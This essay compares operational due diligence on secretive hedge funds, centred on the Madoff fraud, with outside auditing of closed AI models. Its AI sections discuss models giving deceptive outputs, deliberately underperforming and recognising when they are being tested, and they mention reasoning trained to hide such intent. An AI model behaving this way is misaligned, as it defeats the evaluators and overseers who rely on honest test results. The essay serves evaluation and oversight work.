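# What operational due diligence on secretive investment funds teaches about evaluating closed AI models

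## What fund investors and AI assessors cannot see

Operational due diligence means checking an investment firm's people, controls, service providers and records rather than the merits of its investment strategy. It matters most with hedge funds, whose managers often decline to explain in detail how they make their money. Outside testers of advanced AI models are in a similar position because developers keep the models' inner workings, the training data and much of the test evidence to themselves. Fund investors have long experience judging firms they cannot see into. Some of their methods might work on AI companies, but others might depend on features of funds that AI companies lack.

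A hedge fund is a private pool of money that a professional manager invests for others. *Principles and Best Practices for Hedge Fund Investors* (2009), by the Investors' Committee to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, adopts an industry definition in which the manager does not market the fund to the general public, admits only wealthy people and institutions, does not register the fund as an investment company, takes a share of the gains, and lets investors withdraw only at certain times. According to *Hedge Funds*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors typically pay 1 to 2 percent of the fund's value each year plus 15 to 20 percent of its profits. They can usually withdraw money no more than four times a year, and often must first leave it in the fund for at least a year. Unlike mutual funds, which sell to the public, hedge funds generally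 do not have to disclose their holdings publicly.

### Why managers keep secrets, and what investors check instead

A manager who has found an underpriced share needs time to buy it. If rivals see the purchases, they will copy them, the price will rise, and part of the profit will go to people who did none of the research. *Hedge fund skill*, a study of managers who ask the SEC to keep some of their holdings confidential, found that hedge funds making such requests withheld about a third of their portfolios by value, compared with a tenth for banks and insurers. *The impact of portfolio disclosure on hedge fund performance* (Shi, 2017) found that funds performed worse after they began filing Form 13F, the public list of holdings that the SEC requires of larger managers. Their returns also became more like those of other funds in the same style. The drop in performance was concentrated among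 the funds with most to lose from disclosure, as one would expect if the filings revealed trade secrets.

That evidence concerns public disclosure, and secrecy toward a fund's own investors is harder to defend. A consultant quoted in Institutional Investor's *Is Hedge Fund Secrecy a Sign of Skill Or a Red Flag* gave the usual defence, that the least transparent managers tend to be those who have done well enough to dictate terms. Gorovyy, Kelly and Kuzmina (2020) tested this idea in *Does Secrecy Signal Skill?*, using records of what funds told their own investors. Secretive funds did no better than open ones, and through the financial crisis they did significantly worse than peers with the same strategy, possibly because they had been carrying risks that nobody had measured. The Investors' Committee wrote that there are sometimes legitimate competitive reasons for confidentiality, "but often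 there are not". An allocator (an investor, such as a pension fund, that chooses outside managers) can therefore treat a refusal to publish holdings as ordinary, but a refusal to explain them in private deserves more suspicion.

Allocators do two kinds of due diligence on a fund. In investment due diligence, they judge the strategy by asking which markets the manager trades in, what advantage he or she has over competitors and when the approach would lose money. In operational due diligence, they ask who can move the cash, who values the holdings, who audits the accounts and whether the manager has told the truth about his or her past. They can answer the operational questions while learning little about the secret strategy. For example, an allocator can confirm that two people must sign for every transfer without learning any of the fund's positions.

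Some allocators hire specialists for this. *Trust and Delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2009) studied 444 reports from one such firm, each 100 to 200 pages long. The firm's investigators interviewed the manager on site, checked assets and performance with the fund's outside bookkeeper, tried to authenticate the audit and ran background checks on key staff. The SEC (2014) observed more advisers using third parties to validate what managers told them. Some reviews now also cover how managers use AI. Cambridge Associates' *Artificial Intelligence Usage Governance and Compliance* (2026) describes one hedge fund that let staff use personal chatbot accounts for investment work with no policy, no logs and no safeguard against entering confidential data. A reviewer could find that weakness without knowing anything about the fund's trades.

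### One dollar through a fund

A pension fund can invest in a hedge fund directly or through a feeder fund, which collects investors' money and passes it to another manager, usually for a fee. Investors in a feeder fund depend on the feeder's checks as well as the final manager's honesty. This dependence cost investors money when Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008.

The dollar arrives in the hedge fund's bank account, and the administrator, an outside firm that keeps the fund's books, records the pension fund's share. The manager decides to buy a bond, but in a well-run fund only gives the order and never holds the dollar. A prime broker, typically a large bank or brokerage, clears and settles the trade, and may lend the fund money to make it larger. A custodian then holds the bond with the fund's other assets and can confirm that they exist. For hedge funds, the prime broker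 is usually also the custodian. In *Changing relationships*, Akshaya Bhargava of Butterfield Fulcrum said that the broker or custodian handles trading as it happens, and the administrator afterwards books the transactions and reconciles cash and positions.

At the end of the month, the administrator calculates the fund's net asset value, which is everything the fund owns less everything it owes. If that value has risen from $100 million to $101 million, with no money entering or leaving, the return is 1 percent and the teachers' dollar has become $1.01 before fees. The administrator can look up the price of a listed share, but for a bond that rarely trades it may need quotes from dealers or the manager's own estimate. The manager has a conflict of interest in making that estimate, because the performance fee depends on it. The Investors' Committee advised investors to get their statements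 directly from the administrator. An auditor examines the accounts once a year.

None of these firms needs to reveal the strategy to the pension fund, but each keeps records that the manager did not write. Brown and colleagues centre their account of trust on the idea that every dealing between a manager and an outside institution produces information that someone else can verify and compare with the manager's story.

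### What a developer holds and what others see

A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, training data or training methods. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer also has earlier versions of the model, versions without safety training, transcripts of its attempts to provoke bad behaviour, the full results of its internal tests, and the design of the filters that screen questions and answers.

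A customer types something in and reads what comes back, but filters may affect the response. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone restricted to inputs and outputs cannot study these filters separately from the rest of the system. A refusal might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge and a filter stopped the answer.

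Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing the behaviour and risks found in testing and sometimes including findings from outside assessors. It is the closest equivalent to a fund manager's letter to investors, and its readers have the same difficulty. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to judge whether its conclusions generalise and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

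Assessors may get more than customers do. Casper and colleagues set out the types of access that most later work has built on:

| Access | What the assessor can reach | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test questions, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Attacks steered by those probabilities |
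| White-box | Weights; activations (the values computed inside the model for a given input); gradients (how the output would shift if a weight changed slightly); further training, or fine-tuning | Study of internal mechanisms, searches for dormant capabilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, internal test results | Scrutiny of methods and data, better-aimed tests |

Definitions of grey-box access, the middle category, vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on an assessor's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues held that it required something close to white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to a business that runs someone else's model and has its logs, prompts and records of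 tool use, but no access to its internals. A claim that an assessor had "grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the assessor could do.

Black-box testing can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one in a million of the prompts an assessor might try. Ten thousand prompts drawn at random would have about a 1 percent chance of producing at least one such reply (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000). Assessors improve these odds by aiming at likely weak spots, but the result then depends on how well they guess. They also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

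Developers, like fund managers, have legitimate reasons for secrecy. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, recommended giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting weights and training data. The worry has some basis, since Charnock and colleagues note that someone with a model's output probabilities can work out details of its size and architecture. But the parallel with funds is imperfect, because a leaked portfolio costs the fund and its investors money, while a leaked description of a model's safeguards could help an attacker get around them. Some of a developer's secrecy therefore protects the public as well as the company, so an assessor cannot simply push for full disclosure.

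### Error and two kinds of deception

The pension trustee reading "1 percent" and the hospital manager reading a system card both face what economists call the principal-agent problem. Each relies on an agent whose work they cannot observe and whose claims they cannot easily check.

A firm can make such a claim in good faith and still be wrong. A fund manager might value a rarely traded bond with a formula built on bad assumptions and report the result. A developer's staff might test a model with weak prompts, miss an ability that a more patient tester would have found, and report that the model lacks it.

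The firm may instead be lying. A fund manager may invent returns. An AI developer may publish its favourable test runs and drop the others. Casper and colleagues raise another case, in which the developer learns which questions an assessor will ask and adjusts the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Someone inside an honest firm can also deceive it. A trader might hide losing positions, or a clerk might divert client money. At an AI company, the deceiver could be an engineer who manipulates a result to meet a launch date, or it could be the model. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to produce intentionally deceptive outputs and to perform poorly for strategic reasons. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception in tests might partly reflect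 evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Such a result would mislead the developer, who would pass it on in good faith, whether or not a model intends anything in the way a trader does.

An assessor needs different evidence for each of these. Repeating a developer's tests will often expose a mistake, but does little against a developer who chooses which version of the model to hand over. Records kept by an outside party can expose a lying firm, unless the outsider copied them from the firm's books. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels for grading audits, but even the highest level is defined by ruling out material deception by the company, which does not cover the model's own behaviour. The fund administrator's role was not designed for an asset that might behave differently while someone is valuing it.

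### The argument from conditions of transfer

Anyone who recommends a fund method for AI is making an argument of this form, whether or not they spell it out:

1. The method works on funds because some condition holds there.
2. The same condition holds for AI developers.
3. So the method should work on AI developers.

A custodian's confirmation that a fund's assets exist works, when it does, because the custodian is independent of the manager and actually holds the assets. The second premise then becomes the factual question of whether anyone outside an AI company holds the thing that the company's safety claims are about.

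The first premise is easier to get wrong because it is a claim about causes. It requires evidence that the method worked on funds and a correct explanation of why. Brown and colleagues stress that a large audit firm could be ruined by an untrustworthy client and so screens clients before accepting them. If this screening, rather than the skill of the firm's accountants, is why its name on a fund's accounts is reassuring, an AI audit firm with excellent engineers but nothing to lose from an untrustworthy client would have copied the wrong feature.

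If the second premise fails, the method's record with funds is no longer evidence that it works on AI, though it might still work for some other reason. Conditions can also hold partly, or only after a law or contract creates them. The Investors' Committee urged investors to demand independent administrators and custodians because not every fund had them.

Claims about funds and claims about models differ in scope and in whether records can confirm them, and both differences affect every method of assessment. A fund's central claim is one number a month, which can be checked against its holdings and their prices. Even a true number can mislead, since a smooth record may hide a small chance of a very large loss. The Frontier Model Forum gives "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" as an example of a claim about a model. That claim covers every prompt, every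 user and every tool someone might connect to the model, including those nobody has thought of, so no set of records can confirm it.

The other difference is who gets hurt. A bad fund mostly harms its own investors, although a large enough failure can spread through the markets. Some investors, such as the retired teachers, had little say in the choice, but the Investors' Committee could still tell an investor who did not understand a fund to stay out of it. The victims of a criminal who uses a model may never have used it themselves or heard of its developer. Brundage and colleagues describe outsiders as bearing risks that they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. An allocator can decide how much evidence is enough by asking how much it is prepared to lose, but neither a developer nor its customers can decide on that basis for other people.

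## The Madoff fraud and the warnings outsiders had

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known stockbroking firm in New York and had once chaired the Nasdaq stock market. The firm also managed money for clients, including feeder funds with investors around the world. In December 2008 he confessed that the money-management business was a Ponzi scheme, in which a manager pays departing investors with money from new ones. *Madoff fraud puts focus on due diligence*, an article in Risk magazine that month, reported his own estimate of the losses as $50 billion.

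Outsiders had suspected Madoff for years. The SEC received its first serious warning in 1992, and its staff then examined or investigated him five times without discovering that the trades were fictitious. Many of the warnings survive in letters, e-mails and spreadsheets from before the collapse, so the evidence doesn't depend on people who said afterwards that they had seen it coming.

### A strategy that should have had bad months

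Madoff told clients he used a "split-strike conversion". His most persistent critic, Harry Markopolos, who had managed a similar product at a Boston investment firm, explained the strategy to Congress in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009). The manager buys 30 to 35 large American stocks that together should follow the S&P 100, an index of big companies. He sells call options on the index, which oblige him to pay the buyer if the index ends above an agreed level (the strike). He also buys put options, which pay him if the index ends below a lower strike. The puts work like insurance on the stocks, and the money from the calls helps pay for the puts.

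One option contract covers 100 times the index, so at an index level of 600 it matches $60,000 of stock. Suppose a manager with $60,000 of stock sells one call with a strike of 612 and buys one put with a strike of 588. Suppose also that the two options cost the same, so that their prices cancel out. The result a month later depends on the index:

| | Index rises to 630 | Index stays at 600 | Index falls to 570 |
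|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | +$3,000 | $0 | −$3,000 |
| Call the manager sold | −$1,800 | $0 | $0 |
| Put the manager bought | $0 | $0 | +$1,800 |
| Result before dividends | +$1,200 (+2%) | $0 | −$1,200 (−2%) |

This manager gains or loses about 2 percent at most, however far the index moves. In a flat month he earns only dividends, about $47 at the 0.94 percent yearly yield Markopolos cited for the index.

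The manager can make the results steadier by moving the strikes closer together, but this lowers his return. If both strikes are at the same level, the options cancel every movement in the stocks, and he has in effect made a safe loan for a month. Traders will not pay him much more for that than the rate on Treasury bills, the US government's short-term debt. The finance professor Jayanth Varma wrote that Markopolos was right about this and that every course on derivatives teaches it. A manager who wants the chance of earning more than about the Treasury-bill rate therefore has to accept bad months.

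Madoff reported high returns with hardly any bad months. In March 2001, Markopolos sent the SEC his analysis along with the return figures from a feeder fund's marketing sheet (SEC, *Requested Files*, 2001). From January 1993 to March 2000, the returns averaged 1.24 percent a month, and every full year came out between 13 and 17 percent. Madoff reported losses in 3 of those 87 months, while the S&P 500 fell in 26. In August 1998, when the index dropped 14.58 percent, he reported a gain of 0.30 percent.

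Applying the example's strikes to the S&P 500's movements over the same 87 months gives an average return of about 0.8 percent a month, including dividends, with losses in about 25 months. This is a crude version of the strategy, because puts often cost more than calls and a real manager would vary the strikes. But Markopolos also compared Madoff with Gateway, a mutual fund that used a similar method, and found that it earned 10.27 percent a year against Madoff's 15.62. His own firm's product made about two-thirds of the market's return and lost money when the market fell. He later told Congress that Madoff's version would have struggled to beat Treasury bills. Gateway's record suggests that this was too harsh for a decade of rising share prices, but it doesn't explain Madoff's figures.

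Markopolos found the lack of market exposure even more suspicious. Correlation measures how closely two series move together, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect step. A fund that holds large American stocks should rise and fall with them to some extent, even if options limit the swings. Markopolos expected a correlation of about 0.5 with the S&P 500 and would have accepted anything from 0.3 to 0.6, but the marketing sheet listed 0.06. He could compare the returns with the strategy that had supposedly produced them, whereas statistical tests such as the bias ratio use only the returns to detect signs of manipulation.

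Investors had explanations for Madoff's smooth returns. One told Markopolos that Madoff had sold all his stocks in July 1998 and again in December 1999, just before the market fell. Holding cash could explain the small gain in August 1998, but not the 2.72 percent gain Madoff reported in January 2000, when the S&P 500 fell 5.09 percent, because cash was then earning about half a percent a month. Two other investors said that Madoff covered their losses himself in bad months to keep the returns smooth, which Markopolos thought was typical of the stories people tell about Ponzi schemes.

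Carole Bernard and Phelim Boyle, who study derivatives pricing, tested the strategy more formally after the collapse. According to *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, The Madoff Case's summary of their 2009 paper, they compared the returns of Fairfield Sentry, Madoff's largest feeder fund, with what the strategy could have earned at actual index levels and option prices. The fund's returns were too high and much too smooth to have come from the strategy. Bernard and Boyle also concluded, as Markopolos had nine years earlier, that Madoff would have needed more options than existed.

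### Counting the options

Madoff said the calls he sold and the puts he bought each matched the full value of his stocks. At a round index level of 600, each contract covers $60,000 of stock, so hedging $10 billion takes about 167,000 calls and the same number of puts. The International Securities Exchange's market summary, ISE (2005), put the index at about 560 in November 2005, which would require roughly 179,000 of each.

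Exchanges publish the number of contracts outstanding, known as open interest, and Markopolos looked it up in the Wall Street Journal. At the close on 2 May 2000 there were 102,745 calls and 122,731 puts on the S&P 100, across all strikes, expiry dates and holders. The index was higher that day, at 776.75, so each contract covered more stock and a $10 billion portfolio would have needed only about 129,000 calls and as many puts. That was still 25 percent more calls than existed. Markopolos said the check took him less than half an hour.

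The result depends heavily on how much money Madoff managed, which outsiders did not know. In his submission, Markopolos guessed $3 billion to $7 billion. At $3 billion, Madoff would have needed about 38 percent of the calls and 31 percent of the puts. That was possible in principle, so Markopolos had to draw on his knowledge of the market to argue that other traders would have noticed such a large participant and traded against him. The case grew stronger as the estimates rose. A 2003 complaint to the SEC estimated the sum at $8 billion to $10 billion, and Madoff's own filing for January 2008 reported $17.1 billion.

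Madoff could have answered that he bought his options privately from banks, in the over-the-counter market, where no exchange publishes a count. But banks would have had to take the other side of billions of dollars in trades, and they limit how much they will risk with one client. Varma noted that Markopolos asked the SEC to confirm the trades directly with those banks' trading desks. In Congress, Markopolos suggested a simpler test. *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports that he said anyone could have asked the S&P 100 options traders in Chicago whether they had ever dealt with Madoff, and that they would have said no.

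Markopolos could do this arithmetic only because Madoff had described his method in enough detail to show what it would use up, and because an exchange published the total supply. If Madoff had claimed only to have a secret trading formula, Markopolos would have had nothing to count. An AI developer's general assurance that a model is safe is untestable for the same reason, because it does not commit the developer to using a particular amount of anything.

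### One firm doing every job

Madoff's firm acted as its own broker, custodian and administrator, so clients had only his word that the stocks existed, the trades had happened and their statements were accurate.

Some investors thought they had independent confirmation of Madoff's returns. One told Markopolos that Madoff's trade records went straight to the investor's custodian bank, which used them to verify the performance. But the bank did not hold the stocks. It held only paper that Madoff's brokerage had mailed to it, so its verification depended on Madoff's own records being true.

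Firms that had looked into Madoff also told Risk that his auditor had three employees, one of them 78 years old and living in Florida. They said Madoff refused to set up managed accounts, even when refusing could cost him as much as $1 billion in new money. In a managed account, investors keep the assets in their own name and give the manager only the right to trade them, so they can check the holdings at any time.

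Madoff's fees were another warning. At the common rates of 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits, a manager with $7 billion earning 15 percent would collect roughly $350 million a year. Madoff gave up these fees and let feeder funds charge them instead. A skilled investor would be giving away a fortune by doing this, but a manager who needed a steady supply of new money might think it a reasonable price for having the feeder funds bring in investors.

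Most of these facts have a possible innocent explanation. Brokers commonly hold shares for their clients, and a manager who fears being copied might dislike managed accounts. The auditor is much harder to excuse, because three people could not properly check billions of dollars of trading. The combination also mattered. If only the auditor had been weak, an investor could have checked the records of an independent custodian, but Madoff didn't use one.

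### Who stayed out and who invested anyway

In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general told the Senate that numerous private firms had done basic checks and concluded that investing with Madoff was unwise. These firms had no legal power to demand documents. Many did not believe that a common and fairly simple strategy could earn the returns he reported, and several could find no sign that anyone had traded options with him. A London banker told *Risk* that he had tried to replicate the strategy but could not get it to earn those returns.

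One fund of funds reportedly went further, asking Madoff for his trade tickets and comparing them with the public feed that records the time and price of options trades. None matched, and the fund took its money out. Markopolos described this in an e-mail that he forwarded to Kotz (*$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, 2009). He had heard it from a colleague who knew the investor, so the story is hearsay, but the method is sound and any client with trade tickets could have used it. Peak Partners, a fund of funds in Geneva, also reached the right conclusion from outside facts, according to an account that Matthias Knab published after the collapse.

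Other investors had doubts and invested anyway. Markopolos's submission describes a London fund of funds that asked to send in accountants from one of the six largest accounting firms. Madoff's side replied that only his brother could audit the performance, for reasons of secrecy. Despite this warning, the fund of funds invested more than $200 million of its clients' money because it liked the steady returns.

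Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm known for its mathematical methods, had money with Madoff through another fund. Newsday's *East Setauket firm triggered Madoff probe in 2004* reports that its staff worried in internal e-mails in 2003 because they could not work out his strategy. They noticed that he seemed to buy and sell at implausibly good prices, and in one e-mail they explained step by step why his options trades could not have happened either on an exchange or privately. In another e-mail, quoted in Varma's *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies*, they treated a possible fraud as an investment risk, weighing the return against what they might lose through "nasty allegations" and frozen accounts.

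Some investors may have stayed because they had a different theory of what Madoff was hiding. People with money in the fund told Markopolos that Madoff made his profits by seeing his brokerage customers' orders. Trading ahead of those orders, known as front-running, is illegal but can be profitable. Using a standard option-pricing formula, Markopolos estimated that seeing the orders in advance was worth between 3 and 12 cents a share, enough to produce very high returns on the sums he then thought Madoff managed. Investors who believed this theory could expect a scandal and still expect to get their money back.

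Large institutions also lost money. BNP Paribas reported an exposure of €350 million, Man Group $360 million and HSBC about $1 billion. Investors with fewer resources could easily have taken their involvement as a sign that somebody had checked.

### What the SEC received and what it did

Kotz counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, along with two magazine articles that the SEC knew about. His office's consultants reviewed the examinations in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). The warnings that mattered most were these:

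| Date | Warning | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | An associate of Madoff was selling "100%" safe investments and placing all the money with him | Made sure the associate's customers got their money back, and examined Madoff only briefly |
| 2000, 2001 and 2005 | Markopolos's submissions | Opened an investigation only after the last one |
| May 2001 | Articles in *MAR/Hedge* and *Barron's* asked how Madoff's returns could be so steady | Did not examine him |
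| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager questioned the options volume, the auditor and the lack of an independent custodian | Examined him from the Washington office and never finished |
| April 2004 | Staff inspecting Renaissance found its internal e-mails | Examined him from the New York office in 2005 |

Two more complaints came later, one from an anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million and one from a "concerned citizen" who later alleged that Madoff kept two sets of records.

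In 1992 the staff suspected that the associate was running a Ponzi scheme. They did not ask whether Madoff had repaid the associate's customers with other clients' money. They wanted to see the records of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central institution that tracks which brokers hold which American shares, but got their copies from Madoff himself.

The Washington team had a detailed complaint about possible fake trading but chose to look for front-running instead. In December 2003 it drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' own regulator, for Madoff's trading data. According to Kotz, the staff never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to review. Their supervisors then moved them to a project on mutual funds, and nobody returned to the case.

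The New York team was examining Madoff at the same time without knowing about the Washington team, and one of the teams learned of the other from Madoff. He told the New York examiners that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". He also said he had stopped using options in January 2004, but the trade confirmations his firm gave them showed options trades in 2005. The examiners wrote to Barclays, which Madoff said cleared trades for his brokers in London. Barclays replied that his account there was new and had no recent transactions. It also mentioned that a British affiliate did business with him, but nobody contacted the affiliate.

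In late 2005, Markopolos sent his longest submission, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 red flags. Peter Lamore, an examiner on the New York team, had been "a bit spooked" by talk of a Ponzi scheme until he read the submission. The examiners had learned about Madoff's operations largely from Madoff, but in *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (Lamore, 2005), Lamore told colleagues that Markopolos was on "a fishing expedition", wanted a reward, and knew less about those operations than the examiners did.

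The enforcement lawyers who took up the case in 2006 started from the earlier examinations. In testimony the SEC released, one of them said she soon learned that two teams had already looked at the same allegations and that the New York office had not referred its findings for enforcement. Two weak examinations had come to look like evidence in Madoff's favour. The lawyers focused mostly on whether he should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures.

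The lawyers did ask NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. NASD found none, and they took it no further. Suh (May 2006) told colleagues in *Madoff (Certain Hedge Fund Trading Practices, NY-7563-A)* that the team had no options contracts to look at because Madoff said he did not have any. Someone who has bought billions of dollars of private options from banks ought to have the contracts, because they entitle him to be paid.

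### The record at the depository

The most useful outside record was DTC's list of the shares in Madoff's account. If he had bought American stocks for his clients and kept them as custodian, they would have appeared there. After the fraud came to light, the inspector general's consultants obtained the list for 26 January 2005 and compared it with the trade confirmations Madoff had sent to one client, Fairfield Sentry. The confirmations showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies, almost 400 times the 90,200 on DTC's list. Most of those 90,200 probably belonged to his ordinary brokerage business.

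Trading records also conflicted with Madoff's statements. The consultants took the request to NASD that Washington had drafted, changed the dates, and sent it to NASD's successor. Madoff's statements for the Kingate feeder funds showed purchases and sales of 1,643,600 Oracle shares on 14 March 2005, but his whole firm had reported trading about 136,850 that day. For all 14 stocks and four days that the consultants checked, Kingate's claimed volume was at least double what the firm had reported.

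An examiner would still have had to ask for records from a day when Madoff claimed to hold shares. According to the 2003 complaint, client accounts held only cash at the end of each month, and on some days Madoff claimed to have put Fairfield Sentry entirely into Treasury bills. Banks outside the SEC's reach could have held those bills, so a request for the last day of the year might have settled nothing. Madoff also said that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened. The SEC Office of Inspector General thought this unlikely because so few American shares traded there at those hours, but an examiner would have needed help from European regulators to rule it out. A mismatch at DTC would have given the SEC reason to ask for it.

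In 2006, Madoff gave SEC staff his Depository Trust Company (DTC) account number on a Friday and expected a call to the depository to expose him on Monday. "I thought it was the end, game over", he later said, according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*, but SEC staff never made the call.

The staff did not check outside records for several reasons. They were inexperienced, did not fully understand how trades settle, and had defined their task as a search for front-running, which assumes that the trades are real. Members of the New York team believed they might be legally liable if they contacted the feeder funds. Checking Madoff's answers with someone else also meant sending a letter, waiting for a reply and handling a large file of data, while accepting them took no effort. The inspector general found no evidence that Madoff's friends or relatives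 had influenced the work.

### What outsiders could know before 2008

After the collapse, Gregoriou and Lhabitant, in *Madoff*, reviewed warnings that they thought any operational due diligence should have caught. They had the benefit of hindsight, and Markopolos was more careful at the time. His 2001 submission set out three possibilities: that Madoff was brilliant or lucky, that the returns were real but came from something other than the advertised strategy, or that the fund was a Ponzi scheme. He wrote that he had "no hard evidence of fraud". Even in November 2005 he allowed a slight chance that the profits were real and came from front-running. He had ruled out a larger front-running scheme only as estimates of Madoff's assets grew, because the brokerage's customers would have noticed trading on that scale.

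The public evidence was enough to show that Madoff's account of his strategy was false. By the time estimates of the money he managed reached $10 billion, he could not have bought enough options on the exchange to carry out the strategy he described, and his returns did not resemble those of a fund that held large American stocks. But the public evidence could not show that his stock holdings were fictitious. Only the depository, the clearing house and the regulators had that information, and the inspector general noted that feeder funds and their auditors had no right to it.

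An allocator can turn down a manager whose story is false without finding out the truth, and at worst will miss a good investment. Markopolos and the firms that stayed away from Madoff learned about as much as outsiders could, and the feeder funds had enough information to leave. The SEC had to prove what Madoff was doing before it could punish him, but it had the legal power to get that proof and could have closed him down.

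An AI assessor without access to a model's internals is closer to the allocator's position. If a developer's description of its safety testing contradicts facts that anyone can check, a hospital can decide not to buy the model without knowing whether it is dangerous. It is harder to determine from that contradiction whether the model is dangerous, which the public may need to know even if the hospital does not.

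The SEC's examinations also did harm. When investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud. Kotz concluded that this reassured them and brought in more money. The statement was true, but investors could not have known that the examiners had never called the depository.

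## Interviews and questionnaires

The SEC's examiners asked Madoff many questions, but they relied mostly on him to confirm his own answers. Brown and colleagues quote his later advice on investigating a Ponzi scheme, from the Wall Street Journal: "You must do a third-party check. It's an absolute must." Firms that investigate hedge funds for allocators build their interviews around such checks. They ask about facts that someone outside the fund also knows, get the most important answers in writing, and then check the answers with that person.

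### Questions that someone else can answer

An investigator who wants to know whether a manager could steal the fund's cash can start by asking how many people must sign a transfer, whether they all work for the manager, and whether the money can go anywhere or only to the fund's own bank account. The investigator then asks the administrator, the bank or the prime broker the same questions. A manager who overstated the controls would need one of those firms to give the same false account.

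The investigation firm that Brown and colleagues studied called a fund's controls "institutional quality" only if every transfer needed one signature from inside the fund and another from an independent outsider. A quarter of the funds qualified. Many others required two signatures, but two signatures offer little protection if one signatory takes orders from the other.

To ask about lawsuits and regulatory trouble, the firm gave managers a paper form with yes-or-no questions instead of open ones. It had them sign the form and compared their answers with records from third parties.

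If an investigator invites a manager to talk about any legal difficulties, the manager can describe a dispute with a landlord and never mention that a regulator once fined him. He has then misled the investigator without saying anything false. If a form includes the question "Has a regulator ever disciplined you?", he must either admit the fine or sign a false statement. When the investigator later finds a record of the fine, he can't easily claim that the conversation moved on before he could mention it.

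The form also makes the investigator's impressions less important. In conversation, an investigator has to judge whether a manager seems honest, and a practised liar may seem very honest. With the form, the investigator can compare a signed "no" with a court record without making that judgement.

A questionnaire covers only the questions its author thought of. Conversation is better for discovering what to ask, because a manager or a junior accountant may mention a problem the investigator had never considered. The investigator can then use signed answers and outside records to confirm or rule out the problem.

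### How often the answers were wrong

The 444 reports covered funds run by 403 advisers between 2003 and 2008. A report took four to eight weeks to prepare and, by 2009, typically cost $12,500. The managers knew that the firm would check what they told it, and many still gave wrong answers:

| Subject | What the investigators found | Share of funds |
|---|---|---|
| Past lawsuits, regulatory problems and personal background | The manager misrepresented them | 21% |
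| Facts the manager stated orally | Written documents contradicted them | 21% |
| Signatures needed to move money | The administrator described a different procedure | 16% |
| Size of the fund's assets | Another source disagreed (10%), or nobody could verify the figure (8%) | Nearly 19% |
| Past returns | Another source disagreed (5%), or nobody could verify the figure (9%) | 14% |
| Method of pricing the holdings | The administrator described a different method | 4% |
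| Any of the firm's questions | The fund or its administrator refused to answer | 14% |

Using outside records, the investigators found a past lawsuit or regulatory problem at 183 of the funds. The study's percentages imply that 104 of these funds disclosed everything, 28 made a partial disclosure, and 41 disclosed nothing. An investigator who relied only on the signed forms would therefore have wrongly concluded that more than a fifth of the 183 had a clean history.

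Brown and colleagues had no comparison group of managers who faced only an open conversation, so their figures can't show how much the form itself adds. They do show that spoken answers are unreliable even on basic matters. One manager overstated the fund's assets by more than $300 million.

Some of these errors were probably innocent. Managers made spoken mistakes about as often at funds with no legal or regulatory history (20 percent) as at funds with one (22 percent), and disagreements about signatures followed the same pattern. Some managers may have poor memories or not know their own procedures, which an allocator would want to know even though it isn't dishonesty.

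A figure can also go unverified because an outsider will not talk. Most auditors would not discuss their work with the investigators, and some, including large firms, would not even confirm that the fund was a client. Auditors refused even when the fund had given them permission to talk. Verification therefore requires a second source that both knows the answer and is willing to give it.

The percentages cover only funds that an investor had asked the firm about, so they do not describe hedge funds in general. Investors were more likely to ask about large funds with high recent returns, and both returns and inflows peaked shortly before the typical report. They were also more likely to ask about funds that did not use one of the four largest accounting firms, perhaps because this worried them. Such worries would push the discrepancy rates above the industry average. But the managers with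 the most to hide may have turned investigators away and never entered the sample. The researchers corrected for selection in their statistical models, but the percentages in the table are uncorrected.

### Putting questions to AI developers

An assessor of an AI model also needs to know things that tests can't show. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the assessor can read it for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. But if training taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, finding none means little. The assessor would have to ask the developer about the training.

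METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, faced this difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. It also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

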